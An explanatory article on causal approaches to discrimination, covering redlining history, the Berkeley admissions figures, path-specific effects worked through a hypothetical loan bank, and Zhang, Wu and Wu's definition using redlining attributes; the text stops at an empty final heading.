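# Direct and indirect discrimination as causal paths: path-specific effects and redlining attributes in algorithmic decisions

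## Two kinds of discrimination and why statistics alone cannot separate them

Causal definitions of discrimination classify the routes by which a protected attribute can affect a decision. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, that law or morality restricts as a basis for treating people differently. Suppose a bank refuses a home loan to a Black applicant from a mostly Black neighbourhood. The loan officer may have counted her race against her. The bank's scoring formula may have lowered her score because of her zip code, as it would have for a white neighbour. Her income may also have been too low, in which case the bank would have refused anyone with the same income, wherever they lived. The refusal letter would look the same in each case, and more than one of these explanations can be true at once.

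The distinction matters in practice because banks, employers and insurers now rely on models that learn from past decisions. If those decisions were discriminatory, the models are likely to learn the discrimination. Deleting the race column still leaves the zip code, which can act as a proxy for race. In the 2010s computer scientists began using tools from the theory of causation, especially Judea Pearl's work, to estimate how much of a gap between groups comes from each causal path.

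### The two legal categories

Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. The term is used in Britain and the rest of Europe, while American lawyers call it disparate treatment. *A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination* (Zhang, Wu and Wu, 2017) gives the example of a university that rejects a qualified applicant just because she is a woman. A loan officer who holds an applicant's race against them is another example.

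Indirect discrimination, which American lawyers call disparate impact, occurs when a rule that applies to everyone and does not mention the protected attribute puts a protected group at a disadvantage without adequate justification. Lending by zip code is the standard example, since in a segregated city zip code is a good indicator of race. An income requirement may also exclude more Black applicants than white ones, but a lender can usually justify it because income affects the ability to repay. Courts in Europe, Britain and the United States distinguish direct from indirect discrimination in different ways.

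A "direct effect" is the causal influence of one variable on another that does not pass through any third variable under study. The term is not equivalent to either of the legal terms, "direct discrimination" and "indirect discrimination". Finding a direct effect does not by itself settle whether there was direct discrimination in law.

### Where redlining comes from

Lending by zip code shares the name "redlining" with an older practice. In 1933 the US government created the Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC) to refinance the mortgages of people facing foreclosure because of the Depression. Hynsjö and Perdoni (2024) recount in *Mapping Out Institutional Discrimination* that between 1935 and 1939 HOLC agents graded neighbourhoods in more than 200 cities from A to D and coloured the D areas red. On the accompanying forms, the agents described Black, Jewish and some immigrant residents as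 a detrimental influence. The historian Kenneth Jackson rediscovered the maps in the National Archives in the late 1970s and presented them as an example of the systematic refusal of mortgages to whole communities. By then Congress had legislated against the practice with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977.

Historians and economists disagree about how much harm HOLC's maps did. The Chicago Fed's *Revisiting How Two Federal Housing Agencies Propagated Redlining in the 1930s* (2022) reports that HOLC had made 90% of its loans before it began mapping, and that in the three cities studied it lent to Black borrowers largely in proportion to their share of homeowners. The brief puts more blame on the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), a separate agency that insured mortgages. The FHA used its own method and avoided inner-city neighbourhoods and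 Black borrowers from the start. In Baltimore, it insured loans to only 25 Black households between 1935 and 1940. The FHA's maps no longer exist, while HOLC's are well preserved, which may be part of the reason HOLC's became the symbol of redlining. Amy Hillier, who has studied the mortgage records since the 1990s, holds in Penn LDI's *One Agency's Maps Are Known for Documenting Redlining* that redlining was real but that the HOLC maps "were not the smoking gun".

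Other economists do find damage from the maps. Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder compared homes within a quarter of a mile of the map boundaries in 149 cities. The Chicago Fed's *New Data on Thousands of U.S. Neighborhoods Shows Direct Impact of Redlining* (2022) reports their rough estimate that redlining could account for 40 to 50% of the gap in house values across the affected neighbourhoods from 1950 to 1980. A weakness of border comparisons is that the mapmakers often drew their lines where neighbourhoods already differed. Hynsjö and Perdoni avoid this problem by using the fact that HOLC mapped only cities of more than 40,000 residents. They trained an algorithm to draw the maps that smaller cities would have received, then compared red areas in mapped cities with areas the algorithm marked red in unmapped ones. They find that low grades depressed property values until the early 1980s,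 and they detect no effect today. That is probably the best estimate so far, though it depends on how well the algorithm imitates the mapmakers. It also doesn't show how the maps reached lenders. Reaves, Newton and colleagues (2026), in *How the Federal Home Loan Bank Board Shared Home Owners' Loan Corporation*, present evidence that HOLC's parent body shared them with private firms, which Hillier had thought uncommon.

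A second dispute, similar to the question about the refused loan, is whether the mapmakers marked Black neighbourhoods red because Black families lived there or because the housing was cheap and dilapidated and incomes were low. Fishback, LaVoice and colleagues (2023), in *The HOLC Maps*, matched the maps of nine large cities to census records. More than 95% of Black homeowners lived in red areas, although 92% of the homeowners in those areas were white. By simulating moves of households across the boundaries, they estimated that racial bias in drawing the maps explains at most 4 to 20% of the concentration of Black households in red areas. Most Black families lived deep inside districts that met HOLC's criteria for high risk anyway. Decades of discrimination in jobs, schooling and housing had put them there, so race still affected their neighbourhoods' grades indirectly.

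### Drawing the routes

A causal graph is a diagram of variables joined by arrows from cause to effect, with no loops. Zhang and colleagues draw one for the loan, with four variables. Race reaches the decision along three paths, a path being a chain of arrows from the protected attribute to the decision:

- race → loan
- race → zip code → loan
- race → income → loan

Zip code and income are mediators, variables that lie on a path between the protected attribute and the decision. Zhang and colleagues treat the arrow from race to loan as direct discrimination. They treat the path through zip code as indirect discrimination because they assume the bank cannot justify using zip codes. They call a variable whose use cannot be justified a redlining attribute. They regard the path through income as explainable, since a bank may reasonably refuse a loan to someone who earns too little.

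The arrows that a graph leaves out are also assumptions. This graph has no arrow from income to zip code, so it assumes, unrealistically, that income does not affect where people live. It is a toy example, and a serious analysis would need more arrows. The graph also treats race as a cause, which some philosophers reject.

Associations can mislead even in the toy example. Race affects both zip code and income, so average income will differ between zip codes, even though neither zip code nor income affects the other in this graph. Statisticians call a common cause like race a confounder. If an auditor sorts the bank's files by zip code and compares approval rates, part of any difference will come from the residents' race and income, and the auditor will misjudge the effect of the zip code itself.

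An intervention avoids the problem by setting a variable to a chosen value, regardless of what would normally determine it. On the graph, this means erasing every arrow that points into the variable. If the auditor randomly swapped the zip codes on the application forms and changed nothing else, any remaining difference in approvals would be caused by the zip code. Pearl's notation distinguishes observing a variable from intervening on it. P(loan | zip = z) is the approval rate among people who live in z, and P(loan | do(zip = z)) is the approval rate if everyone is assigned the zip code z. The two generally differ when there is a confounder.

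Interventions describe what would happen across a population. A counterfactual question concerns a case that has already occurred, such as whether the bank would have lent to this applicant if she had been white. To answer it, one infers the facts missing from the file from what happened, changes the variable in question, and works out the consequences with those missing facts held fixed. If the bank refused her despite a good income, she probably met a strict loan officer, and the imagined white applicant has to meet the same officer. Whether that imagined applicant should also have a different address and income depends on which paths one wants to examine.

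### The Berkeley admissions figures

The best-known example of a gap with no visible causal path comes from the University of California, Berkeley. For the autumn of 1973, its graduate programmes considered 8,442 men and 4,321 women, and admitted about 44% of the men and 35% of the women. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. But when Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and William O'Connell examined each department separately in a 1975 article in *Science*, they found a significant bias against women in only four of the 85 departments, and against men in six.

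The University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, an extract from a statistics textbook by Freedman, Pisani and Purves, gives the figures for the six largest departments:

| Department | Admission rate, women | Admission rate, men | Number of women applying | Number of men applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 62% | 108 | 825 |
| B | 68% | 63% | 25 | 560 |
| C | 34% | 37% | 593 | 325 |
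| D | 35% | 33% | 375 | 417 |
| E | 24% | 28% | 393 | 191 |
| F | 7% | 6% | 341 | 373 |
| All six | 30% | 45% | 1,835 | 2,691 |

Women had a higher admission rate than men in four of the six departments and an only slightly lower rate in the other two, yet their overall rate was about 14 percentage points lower because of where they applied. Just over half of the men but only 7% of the women applied to departments A and B, which admitted well over half of their applicants. The other departments rejected most of theirs. To remove the influence of department choice, the textbook weights each department's admission rates for men and women by its total number of applicants. The weighted rates in the University of Pennsylvania extract are 39% for men and 43% for women.

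On a causal graph, sex has an arrow to admission and another to department choice, which also has an arrow to admission. The raw gap in admission rates combines the effects of both paths, so it would look the same whether committees had marked women down or women had applied to departments that were harder to get into. Zhang and colleagues criticize the standard measures of discrimination, such as the difference in approval rates between two groups, for the same reason. Each measure combines direct discrimination, indirect discrimination and differences with an acceptable explanation.

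Comparing admission rates within departments isolates the arrow from sex to admission only if nothing else affects both where people apply and whether they get in. Suppose a department has 100 male and 100 female applicants. Half of the men are strong candidates and half are weak, but all of the women are strong because weaker women did not dare to apply. The department admits 40 of the 50 strong men, 10 of the 50 weak men and 50 of the 100 women. Both sexes have an admission rate of 50%, even though the department treats women worse, admitting 80% of strong men but only 50% of strong women.

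The Berkeley data contain no measure of qualification, so they cannot rule this out. Bickel and his colleagues judged that the committees were fair on the whole, and that upbringing and education had steered women towards crowded and poorly funded fields long before they applied. That reading is plausible, but it rests on beliefs about the applicants that do not come from the data. It also leaves open the moral question of whether the path through department choice is acceptable.

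### Two causal stories with the same data

Better data would help at Berkeley, but Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) proved in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* that no statistical test can always reveal the route, no matter how many variables and people the data cover.

They target observational criteria, meaning every test of fairness that depends only on the joint distribution of the variables, which is how often each combination of values occurs. One such criterion, demographic parity, requires the prediction to be statistically independent of the protected attribute, so that each group receives the same distribution of scores. Another, equalized odds, requires that independence among people with the same actual outcome, for instance among those who repaid. For the proof, they turn two scenarios from earlier work by Hardt, Price and Srebro into systems of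 equations that generate exactly the same joint distribution.

A lender's file can illustrate the equations. It records each applicant's group, credit record, rating and, later, whether they repaid. Half of the applicants are in the group coded +1 and half in the group coded −1. The lender wants the score that best predicts repayment.

In the earned-rating story, group membership affects the rating, and the rating alone determines the chance of repayment, which is 1/(1 + e^(−2 × rating)). The rating and group membership together determine the record, which equals the rating minus the group code. The best score is the rating itself.

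In the added-bonus story, group membership affects repayment directly. In group +1, 88% repay, compared with 12% in group −1. The record is +1 for people who repay and −1 for people who don't, plus random error. The rating is now a by-product, equal to the record plus the group code. The best score is the same sum, so it again equals the rating and gives a member of group +1 two points more than a member of group −1 with the same record.

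Nobody could tell from the files which story is true, because every frequency is the same in both. For example, someone with a rating of 0.5 repays with a probability of 73% in either story, whichever group they belong to. But if the rating is a fair basis for lending, the stories differ morally. In the earned-rating story, group membership affects the score only through the rating, which is unobjectionable. In the added-bonus story, the score depends directly on group membership, bypassing the rating as a cause. An observational criterion must classify both stories the same way because their data are the same, so it will be wrong about one of them, however large the sample of these variables.

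Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge a limit to the proof. The two distributions coincide only because the numbers fit together exactly. Researchers who infer causal graphs from data often rule out such coincidences by assuming faithfulness, which means that two variables are independent only if the structure of the graph makes them so, not because influences happen to cancel. Under this assumption, data could distinguish the two graphs. Kilbertus and colleagues reply that exact relations of this sort arise naturally when people design predictors. The reply is somewhat persuasive, because a rating computed by adding up other columns of the file has an exact relation to those columns by construction.

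Assuming faithfulness would not help with the Berkeley data. A graph with an arrow between every pair of its three variables implies no independence, so it is compatible with any admission figures. The same figures are equally compatible with the graph in which the arrow runs from department to sex. We can rule that graph out because we know that applying to a department does not change anyone's sex. Most arrows are harder to settle, and anyone who disputes a causal finding of discrimination can begin by disputing the graph.

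## Path-specific effects, with a worked loan example

People who agree on the graph of a loan decision still have to measure how much each path matters, which they can do with path-specific effects. A path-specific effect is how much the decision would change if only the chosen paths passed on a change in the protected attribute. Pearl gave a general definition in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001). The epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland had reached much the same idea of a direct effect in 1992. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl worked out when experiments can measure path-specific effects in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (2005), and Zhang and colleagues applied that paper's definition to discrimination.

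### The bank's figures

Take a bank whose decisions follow the graph from the loan example, in which race affects the loan directly, through zip code and through income. Let Z be 1 for applicants who live in a redlined zip code and 0 for everyone else. Let I be 1 for applicants with a high income and 0 for the rest. Among Black applicants, 60% live in a redlined zip code and 40% have a high income. Among white applicants, the figures are 20% and 60%. Within each group zip code and income are independent, so knowing one does not help to predict the other. The probability of approval is:

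- 0.30 − 0.20Z + 0.40I for Black applicants
- 0.35 − 0.10Z + 0.40I for white applicants

The formulas give these chances of approval:

| Applicant's situation | Black applicants | White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Low income, redlined zip code | 10% | 25% |
| Low income, other zip code | 30% | 35% |
| High income, redlined zip code | 50% | 65% |
| High income, other zip code | 70% | 75% |

White applicants do better in every row, so the bank takes race itself into account. It also penalizes a redlined zip code by 20 percentage points if the applicant is Black and by only 10 if the applicant is white. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one variable depends on the value of another. A high income adds 40 points for everyone, so income is not part of any interaction.

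Putting each group's shares into its own formula gives its overall approval rate:

- Black applicants: 0.30 − 0.20 × 0.6 + 0.40 × 0.4 = 0.34
- White applicants: 0.35 − 0.10 × 0.2 + 0.40 × 0.6 = 0.57

The gap is 0.23, or 23 percentage points.

### Total and controlled direct effects

Y is the decision, 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. Y(a) is the decision an applicant would receive if her race were a and her zip code and income took the values they would then have. The total effect of changing race from a baseline a' to a is E[Y(a)] − E[Y(a')], where E is the average over all applicants. Nothing in this graph affects race, so race and the decision have no confounder, and the total effect equals the raw gap of 23 points.

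A total effect of zero does not rule out discrimination. In an example from *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022), female employees perform better than their male colleagues, but the employer underpays women by just enough to cancel the advantage. The women earn what they would have earned as men, despite the direct discrimination. To detect it, an auditor has to separate the direct effect of gender on pay from the indirect effect through performance.

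The direct arrow is the easiest to isolate because the auditor can hold the mediators fixed. If m is a combination of zip code and income, the controlled direct effect is E[Y(a, m)] − E[Y(a', m)]. At this bank, treating a Black applicant as white adds 15 points if she lives in a redlined zip code and 5 points if she lives elsewhere, whatever her income. But each value of m has its own controlled direct effect, and the definition provides no basis for choosing among them.

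An auditor cannot isolate an indirect effect by holding variables fixed. To isolate the path through zip code, the auditor has to let race affect zip code while preventing race from directly affecting the bank's decision. Fixing income blocks the income path, but the direct arrow from race to loan has no variable on it to fix. Fixing race would block every path, including the one through zip code.

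Subtracting the controlled direct effect from the total effect doesn't solve the problem either, because it leaves 8 points if the auditor fixed a redlined zip code and 18 points if the auditor fixed another one. Subtraction does work in linear models, where each cause adds a separate amount to the outcome. In other models, the indirect effect had no accepted definition, and Pearl had written in a book a year earlier that the concept lacked operational meaning.

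### Giving the bank one race and the zip code another

Pearl's solution was to control the value each arrow passes on, without fixing the variables themselves. The bank's decision can then respond to one value of race while the mediators respond to another. If M stands for the mediators, Y(a, M(a')) is the decision an applicant would receive if the bank treated her as a member of group a, while her zip code and income were what they would have been if she belonged to group a'. This is called a nested counterfactual because one counterfactual, M(a'), is an input to another.

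Nabi and Shpitser (2018), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, illustrate the idea with smoking, which exposes people to both smoke and nicotine. Suppose smoke causes lung cancer and nicotine affects health only in other ways. A nicotine patch gives someone a smoker's nicotine exposure and a non-smoker's smoke exposure, so it combines two values of "smoking" in one person. Experiments in which researchers send employers identical résumés under Black-sounding and white-sounding names similarly change the race the employer perceives without changing the applicant's qualifications.

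Two effects follow from the notation:

- The natural direct effect is E[Y(a, M(a'))] − E[Y(a')]. The bank's treatment of race changes, and the mediators stay as they were.
- The natural indirect effect is E[Y(a', M(a))] − E[Y(a')]. The mediators change, and the bank's treatment of race stays as it was.

Pearl calls the effects "natural" because applicants keep the mediator values they would have had anyway, instead of all receiving the same one. He illustrates the difference with a patient who takes aspirin only when taking a certain drug, which works for this patient only in combination with aspirin. The drug has no natural direct effect for this patient, who would not have taken aspirin without it. Its controlled direct effect is positive if a doctor makes sure the patient takes aspirin either way.

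If the graph is right and leaves out no common causes, both effects can be computed from ordinary data. The natural direct effect is the sum, over all values m of the mediators, of

[P(approval | a, m) − P(approval | a', m)] × P(m | a').

The natural indirect effect is the sum of

P(approval | a', m) × [P(m | a) − P(m | a')].

With Black as the baseline, the first sum applies the white formula to Black applicants' own zip codes and incomes: 0.35 − 0.10 × 0.6 + 0.40 × 0.4 = 0.45. The natural direct effect is 0.45 − 0.34 = 0.11. This equals the average of the two controlled effects weighted by where Black applicants live, 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 points. For the indirect effect, the bank keeps its formula for Black applicants, but they have the zip codes and incomes of white applicants. Their approval rate would be 0.30 − 0.20 × 0.2 + 0.40 × 0.6 = 0.50, so the indirect effect is 0.50 − 0.34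 = 0.16.

Pearl illustrates a practical use of the indirect effect with a hypothetical law that forbids employers to ask job applicants about their sex. If nothing else in the application reveals it, any remaining preference for men must come through qualifications, and the indirect effect predicts its size from data collected before the ban. Similarly, if the bank hid race from its loan officers and used the Black formula for everyone, it would approve 34% of Black applicants and 50% of white ones, leaving the 16-point gap just calculated.

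### Choosing any set of paths

The 16 points combine the paths through zip code and income, which Zhang and colleagues judge differently. To separate them, we change race only along the arrow from race to zip code. The nested counterfactual becomes Y(a', Z(a), I(a')), where a' is Black, the baseline, and a is white. It is the decision an applicant would receive if the bank treated her as Black and she had the income she would have as a Black woman, but the zip code she would have as a white woman. The approval rate would be 0.30 − 0.20 × 0.2 + 0.40 × 0.4 = 0.42, so the zip code path has an effect of 8 points. Changing only income also gives 42%, so the income path has an effect of 8 points too.

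On any graph, an arrow on a chosen path passes on the changed value of its cause, while every other arrow passes on the value the cause would have had at the baseline. Each variable then responds to its inputs as usual. The path-specific effect is the average decision in this modified model minus the average decision at the baseline. Choosing every path gives the total effect, and choosing only the direct arrow gives the natural direct effect.

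On longer paths, one variable may have to take two values at once. Suppose, more realistically, that income also influences where people live. The effect along race → income → zip code → loan then requires Y(a', I(a'), Z(a', I(a))). The zip code depends on the income the applicant would have had as a white woman, while the bank sees the income she has as a Black woman. The definition still makes sense, but Pearl pointed out that such an effect is not identifiable, meaning that the data and the graph together do not determine its value.

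The table below gives the bank's results from both baselines. The Black baseline starts from Black applicants' approval rate of 34%, which rises when we imagine them as white along the chosen paths. The white baseline starts from white applicants' rate of 57%, which falls when we imagine them as Black along those paths.

| Paths that pass on the change | Approval rate and gain, Black baseline | Approval rate and loss, white baseline |
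|---|---|---|
| Direct arrow | 45%, gain of 11 points | 50%, loss of 7 points |
| Zip code | 42%, gain of 8 points | 53%, loss of 4 points |
| Income | 42%, gain of 8 points | 49%, loss of 8 points |
| Direct arrow and zip code | 49%, gain of 15 points | 42%, loss of 15 points |
| Zip code and income | 50%, gain of 16 points | 45%, loss of 12 points |
| All three | 57%, gain of 23 points | 34%, loss of 23 points |

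### Why the effects do not add up

From the Black baseline, the three single-path effects sum to 27 points, but the whole gap is 23. The 4-point difference comes from the two paths that Zhang and colleagues would condemn, the direct arrow and the zip path. These paths have separate effects of 11 and 8 points, which sum to 19, but their joint effect is 15. Zhang and colleagues note that direct and indirect effects need not sum to their joint effect, but they don't explain why.

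The direct and indirect effects add up to more than the total effect because race and zip code interact. The bank takes an extra 10 points from Black applicants in redlined zip codes. A Black applicant who lives in one, but would live elsewhere if she were white, would avoid this penalty if the bank treated her as white or if she had the other address. Both effects therefore include her 10 points, although she can lose them only once. The share of people living in redlined zip codes differs by 40 percentage points between the groups, so the sum counts 40% of the 10-point penalty, or 4 points, twice.

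The philosopher Naftali Weinberger points out in *Path-Specific Effects* (2019) that the double counting is worst when changing either path alone would reverse the decision. Suppose a bank refuses only applicants who are both Black and from a redlined zip code. A refused woman who would live outside the redlined zip codes if she were white would get the loan if the bank treated her as white but her zip code stayed the same, or if only her zip code changed. The effect along each path is 100 percentage points, and so is the total effect.

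Pearl proved that the total effect of a change always equals its direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change. At the loan bank, the direct effect is a gain of 11 points and the reverse indirect effect is a loss of 12, so the total is 11 − (−12) = 23. The roles can also be swapped. The indirect effect is a gain of 16 points and the reverse direct effect is a loss of 7, so the total is again 16 − (−7) = 23. In Weinberger's explanation of the first version, the direct path alone raises approvals by 11 points, and the indirect path adds the other 12 with the direct change already in place.

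Critics have objected to the mixture of directions. *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis* (Plečko, 2024) traces it to interaction and recommends a version by the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele that keeps both effects in the same direction and adds a separate interaction term. For the bank, this gives 11 + 16 − 4 = 23. This version is probably the most informative because it shows how many points cannot be assigned to either route alone.

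Authors also define "indirect effect" differently. Nabi and Shpitser define it as what remains after the direct effect, E[Y(a)] − E[Y(a, M(a'))], so the two add up to the total effect. From the Black baseline, their indirect effect is 12 points and Pearl's is 16, though both are called the "natural indirect effect".

### Why the baseline matters

With white applicants as the baseline, the direct, zip code and income paths cause losses of 7, 4 and 8 points. These add up to 19, which this time is less than the total effect. The zip code path has half the effect it had before because the bank's penalty for a redlined zip code is only 10 points when it treats the applicant as white. The direct effect is smaller because the bank discriminates most in redlined zip codes, where few white applicants live. Only the income path has the same effect with either baseline.

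The choice of baseline can determine whether discrimination is found. Zhang and colleagues claim discrimination along a path when its effect exceeds a threshold, for example 5 percentage points. With the same bank, applicants and graph, the effect along the zip path is 8 points from the Black baseline, which is over that threshold, and 4 points from the white baseline, which is under it.

Their own test would find discrimination along the zip path, because it measures discrimination against a group from that group's baseline. Their second calculation starts from the other group's baseline and tests for discrimination against that group. Here it would find discrimination only if white applicants gained more than 5 points from the change, and they would lose.

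Even with a fixed baseline, the effects depend on what the bank has already reformed. Suppose it first adopts the white formula for everyone. The approval rate for Black applicants rises to 45%, and the zip path now has an effect of only 4 points, even from the Black baseline. An auditor would therefore condemn the use of zip codes before this reform but accept it afterward.

Specialists have also used opposite baselines to formalize the same legal question. In *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel* (1996), a US appeals court asked whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race or sex and everything else been the same. Pearl reads this as a natural direct effect, as do Nabi and Shpitser. Pearl takes men as the baseline and calculates how hiring of men would change if employers treated their applications as though they came from women. Nabi and Shpitser take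 women as the baseline and consider what would happen if employers treated them as men. For a complaint by a woman, the second reading is closer to the court's question, because it keeps her qualifications as they are and changes only how the employer treats her.

The white baseline suits the question of whether a white applicant who got the loan would still have got it if the bank had treated him as Black. Weinberger calls effects measured from the starting point of a change "sufficient" and those measured from its end point "necessary". For the change from Black to white, the sufficient direct effect is 11 points, which is how much the direct path alone can raise the approval rate. The necessary direct effect is 7 points, the part of the white applicants' approval rate that would disappear without the direct path. The two kinds of effect concern people in different situations, so neither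 is the correct one in general.

### What a path contributes

Weinberger (2022), in *Path-Specific Discrimination*, argues that it is ambiguous to call these numbers the paths' contributions to the gap. When race and zip code interact, the direct influence of race on the decision depends on zip code, which itself depends on race, so race has no single direct contribution that holds for every zip code. The effect of a particular change in race through the direct arrow alone is still well defined, because everything off that arrow stays as it was before the change. But changing from Black to white has a different effect from changing from white to Black, and "the contribution of the path" could refer to either. Whether discrimination consists in the path itself or in the size of its effect is a separate moral question.

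The language of contributions is still common. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) describes path-specific effects as isolating contributions along sets of paths. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) finds a difference of about 19 percentage points between men and women in a model's predictions of income from census data, and reports that the direct effect accounts for most of it, at about 16 points.

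Percentages make the ambiguity harder to notice. *Decomposing Discrimination* (Rajamanickam, 2026) analysed 89,465 applications for home loans in New York State in 2022. Lenders refused Black applicants more often than white applicants, by 7.9 percentage points. The paper attributes about 23% of the gap to the direct path and 77% to financial features such as debt and income. It calculates the direct part using the financial features of white applicants, and the indirect part with every applicant treated as Black. The same method applied to the loan bank would assign 7 points of its 23-point gap, or 30%, to the direct path. Using the financial features of Black applicants for the direct part instead would assign it 11 points, or 48%. Both splits add up to the full gap, so a reader who sees only one may not notice that another was possible. The New York estimate also depends on strong assumptions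 about unrecorded factors such as inherited wealth, and is more useful as an illustration than as a measure of how lenders there behave.

Averaging over the two baselines gives a single figure for each path at the loan bank: 9 points for the direct arrow, 6 for zip code and 8 for income, which sum to exactly 23. These averages do not describe what would happen to any applicant. Black applicants would gain 11 points if treated as white, and white applicants would lose 7 if treated as Black, so the 9 is a convention for dividing up the interaction. *Discrimination Through the Lens of Philosophy of Science* (Weinberger, 2024) treats the choice of which effects to use as a matter for philosophical analysis, and more data on the bank's lending would not settle it.

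If there is no interaction, the gap can safely be divided into contributions from each path. Suppose the bank also deducted 20 points from white applicants for a redlined zip code, so that their formula became 0.35 − 0.20Z + 0.40I. Their approval rate would be 55%, and the gap would be 21 points. The direct arrow would account for 5 points, zip code for 8 and income for 8. These amounts would be the same from either baseline and in any combination, except that reversing the change would reverse the sign. In a linear model like this, the effect along a path is the product of the numbers on its arrows. The zip code path's 8 points are the 0.20 penalty times the 40-point difference in the share of applicants living in redlined zip codes.

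Many credit models are not linear in this sense, even without an interaction term. A logistic model adds up points for each feature and converts the total into a probability along an S-shaped curve. Suppose an applicant has a 50% chance of approval, and two changes would each add one point to her total. Either change alone raises her chance to 73%, and both together raise it to 88%. The separate gains of 23 percentage points sum to 46, but the joint gain is 38. The effects add up in points but not in probabilities, which auditors usually use to report gaps.

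Plečko tested ten real datasets from fields including banking, medicine and criminal justice, and found that direct and indirect effects interacted in several, including 2018 US census data on sex and income. Failing to find an interaction is weaker evidence than finding one, because a test on the whole population can miss interactions that cancel out. If zip code increased the direct effect of race for half the applicants and reduced it equally for the other half, the average interaction would be zero.

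## The definition by redlining attributes

The effect measured in a loan file depends on which causal paths are included, so a definition of discrimination has to specify which paths count. Zhang and colleagues leave part of that choice to the user, who lists the redlining attributes. Their paper also gives an algorithm for removing both the direct and indirect effects from the data.

### How the definition works

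The method starts from a file of past decisions. C is the protected attribute, with the value c− for the group that may have suffered discrimination and c+ for the other group. E is the decision, with e+ for approval and e− for refusal. The user needs a causal graph of the attributes in the file and the list of redlining attributes, R. The paths from C to E then fall into three classes:

- The direct set contains only the arrow C → E.
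- The indirect set contains every path that passes through at least one attribute in R.
- All other paths are explainable, and their effect does not count as discrimination.

Direct discrimination exists if changing c− to c+ along the direct set raises the approval rate by more than a threshold τ. Indirect discrimination exists if the same change along the indirect set raises it by more than τ.

The effect along the direct set is the natural direct effect from the baseline c−. For the indirect effect, one writes the approval rate as a product of probabilities, one for each attribute given its causes. The value c+ goes into the factors for attributes where a path of the indirect set begins, and c− stays in the rest. With zip code as the only redlining attribute, the effect at the loan bank is the sum, over all zip codes z and incomes i, of

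P(e+ | Black, z, i) × P(z | white) × P(i | Black),

minus P(e+ | Black), which comes to 8 points. The procedure breaks down when a path of the indirect set and an explainable path begin at the same attribute, and the algorithm then returns "unknown".

With a threshold of 5 points, the bank discriminates directly (11 points) and indirectly (8 points). The indirect effect doubles to 16 points if the auditor adds income to R and falls to zero if the auditor leaves R empty, but the direct effect is 11 points whatever R contains.

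The explainable part is harder to quantify. Subtracting 11 and 8 from the total of 23 leaves 4 points, but the income path alone has an effect of 8, because the direct and zip code effects overlap. The separate thresholds also let a bank pass both tests with a direct effect of 4 points and an indirect effect of 4 points, even if the two together disadvantage Black applicants by 8 points.

A path counts as indirect discrimination if it passes through at least one redlining attribute, even if the decision-maker never uses that attribute. Suppose living in a redlined zip code makes it harder to find a well-paid job, and the bank looks only at income. The path race → zip code → income → loan still counts as indirect discrimination by the bank, because it passes through zip code. Zhang and colleagues justify R by what the decision-maker may use, but their path set also includes influences from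 long before the application.

The definition extends to more than two groups by comparing the protected group with each of the others. For decisions that are amounts, such as the size of a loan, average amounts replace the approval rates.

### What earlier methods could not separate

Computer scientists had already spent almost a decade looking for discrimination in data. Zhang, Wu and Wu review this work in *Causal Modeling-Based Discrimination Discovery and Removal*, the longer journal version of their paper. In 2008 Dino Pedreschi, Salvatore Ruggieri and Franco Turini proposed extracting rules from a file, such as "applicants with a low income and a redlined zip code are refused", and recording how often each rule holds. A rule that holds more often when race is added to its conditions may indicate discrimination.

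Suppose the loan bank has equal numbers of Black and white applicants. Among low-income applicants from redlined zip codes, it refuses 87% overall, 90% of Black applicants and 75% of white applicants. The increase from 87% to 90% looks small only because most applicants in this group are Black, so the overall rate is close to the rate for Black applicants. An increase of any size is an association, which can have several causes.

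Indrė Žliobaitė, Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders recognized in 2011 that legitimate attributes can explain part of a gap. If income is a legitimate attribute, one can compare the bank's applicants within each income band. The bank approves 18% of Black and 33% of white applicants with low incomes, and 58% of Black and 73% of white applicants with high incomes. The 15-point gap in both bands equals the joint effect of the direct arrow and the zip code path. The comparison therefore handles income correctly at this bank, but it can't show how much of the gap comes from race itself and how much from zip codes.

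Causal approaches to discrimination also predate 2017. *A multidisciplinary survey on discrimination analysis* (Romei and Ruggieri, 2013) linked Pearl's direct effect to *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, and Zhang and colleagues published causal tests for direct discrimination in 2016. The new element in their 2017 definition was the set of paths through redlining attributes.

### The 5% threshold

Zhang and colleagues leave τ to the user and set it at 0.05 in their main experiments. As a legal precedent, they state that British legislation of 1975 on sex discrimination sets the threshold at a 5% difference. The definition of discrimination in the *Sex Discrimination Act 1975* contains no such figure. It has two main parts:

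- A person discriminates against a woman by treating her less favourably than a man on the ground of her sex.
- A person also discriminates by applying the same requirement to both sexes if the proportion of women who can comply is "considerably smaller" than the proportion of men, the requirement is not justifiable irrespective of sex, and it is to the woman's detriment that she cannot comply.

A later amended text, the *Sex Discrimination Act 1975 (repealed)*, keeps the phrase "considerably smaller". The comparison of proportions appears only in the second part of the definition and concerns who can meet a requirement. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, apply their threshold to the effect on decisions, for both direct and indirect discrimination.

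A later paper from the same research group, *On Discrimination Discovery and Removal in Ranked Data using Causal Graph* (Wu, Zhang and Wu, 2018), gives another origin for the 5% figure. It reports that Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission treats a 5% gender pay gap as significant. That is a relative difference in pay, whereas the 2017 paper uses an absolute difference in approval rates. Romei and Ruggieri found no strict threshold in European Union law, and the best-known American rule of thumb uses the ratio of two selection rates. The 5% figure is best understood as a convention that users can change.

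Any threshold on an average effect is a poor test for direct discrimination under the Act, because treating one woman unfavourably is enough to breach the Act. Suppose one loan officer in twenty refuses every Black applicant and the others ignore race. The direct effect cannot exceed 5 percentage points, so the test would not detect the discrimination. An absolute difference is also a poor measure when few applicants succeed. If an employer hires 4% of male applicants and 1% of female applicants, the 3-point difference is under the threshold, although men are four times as likely to be hired.

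### Results from two censuses

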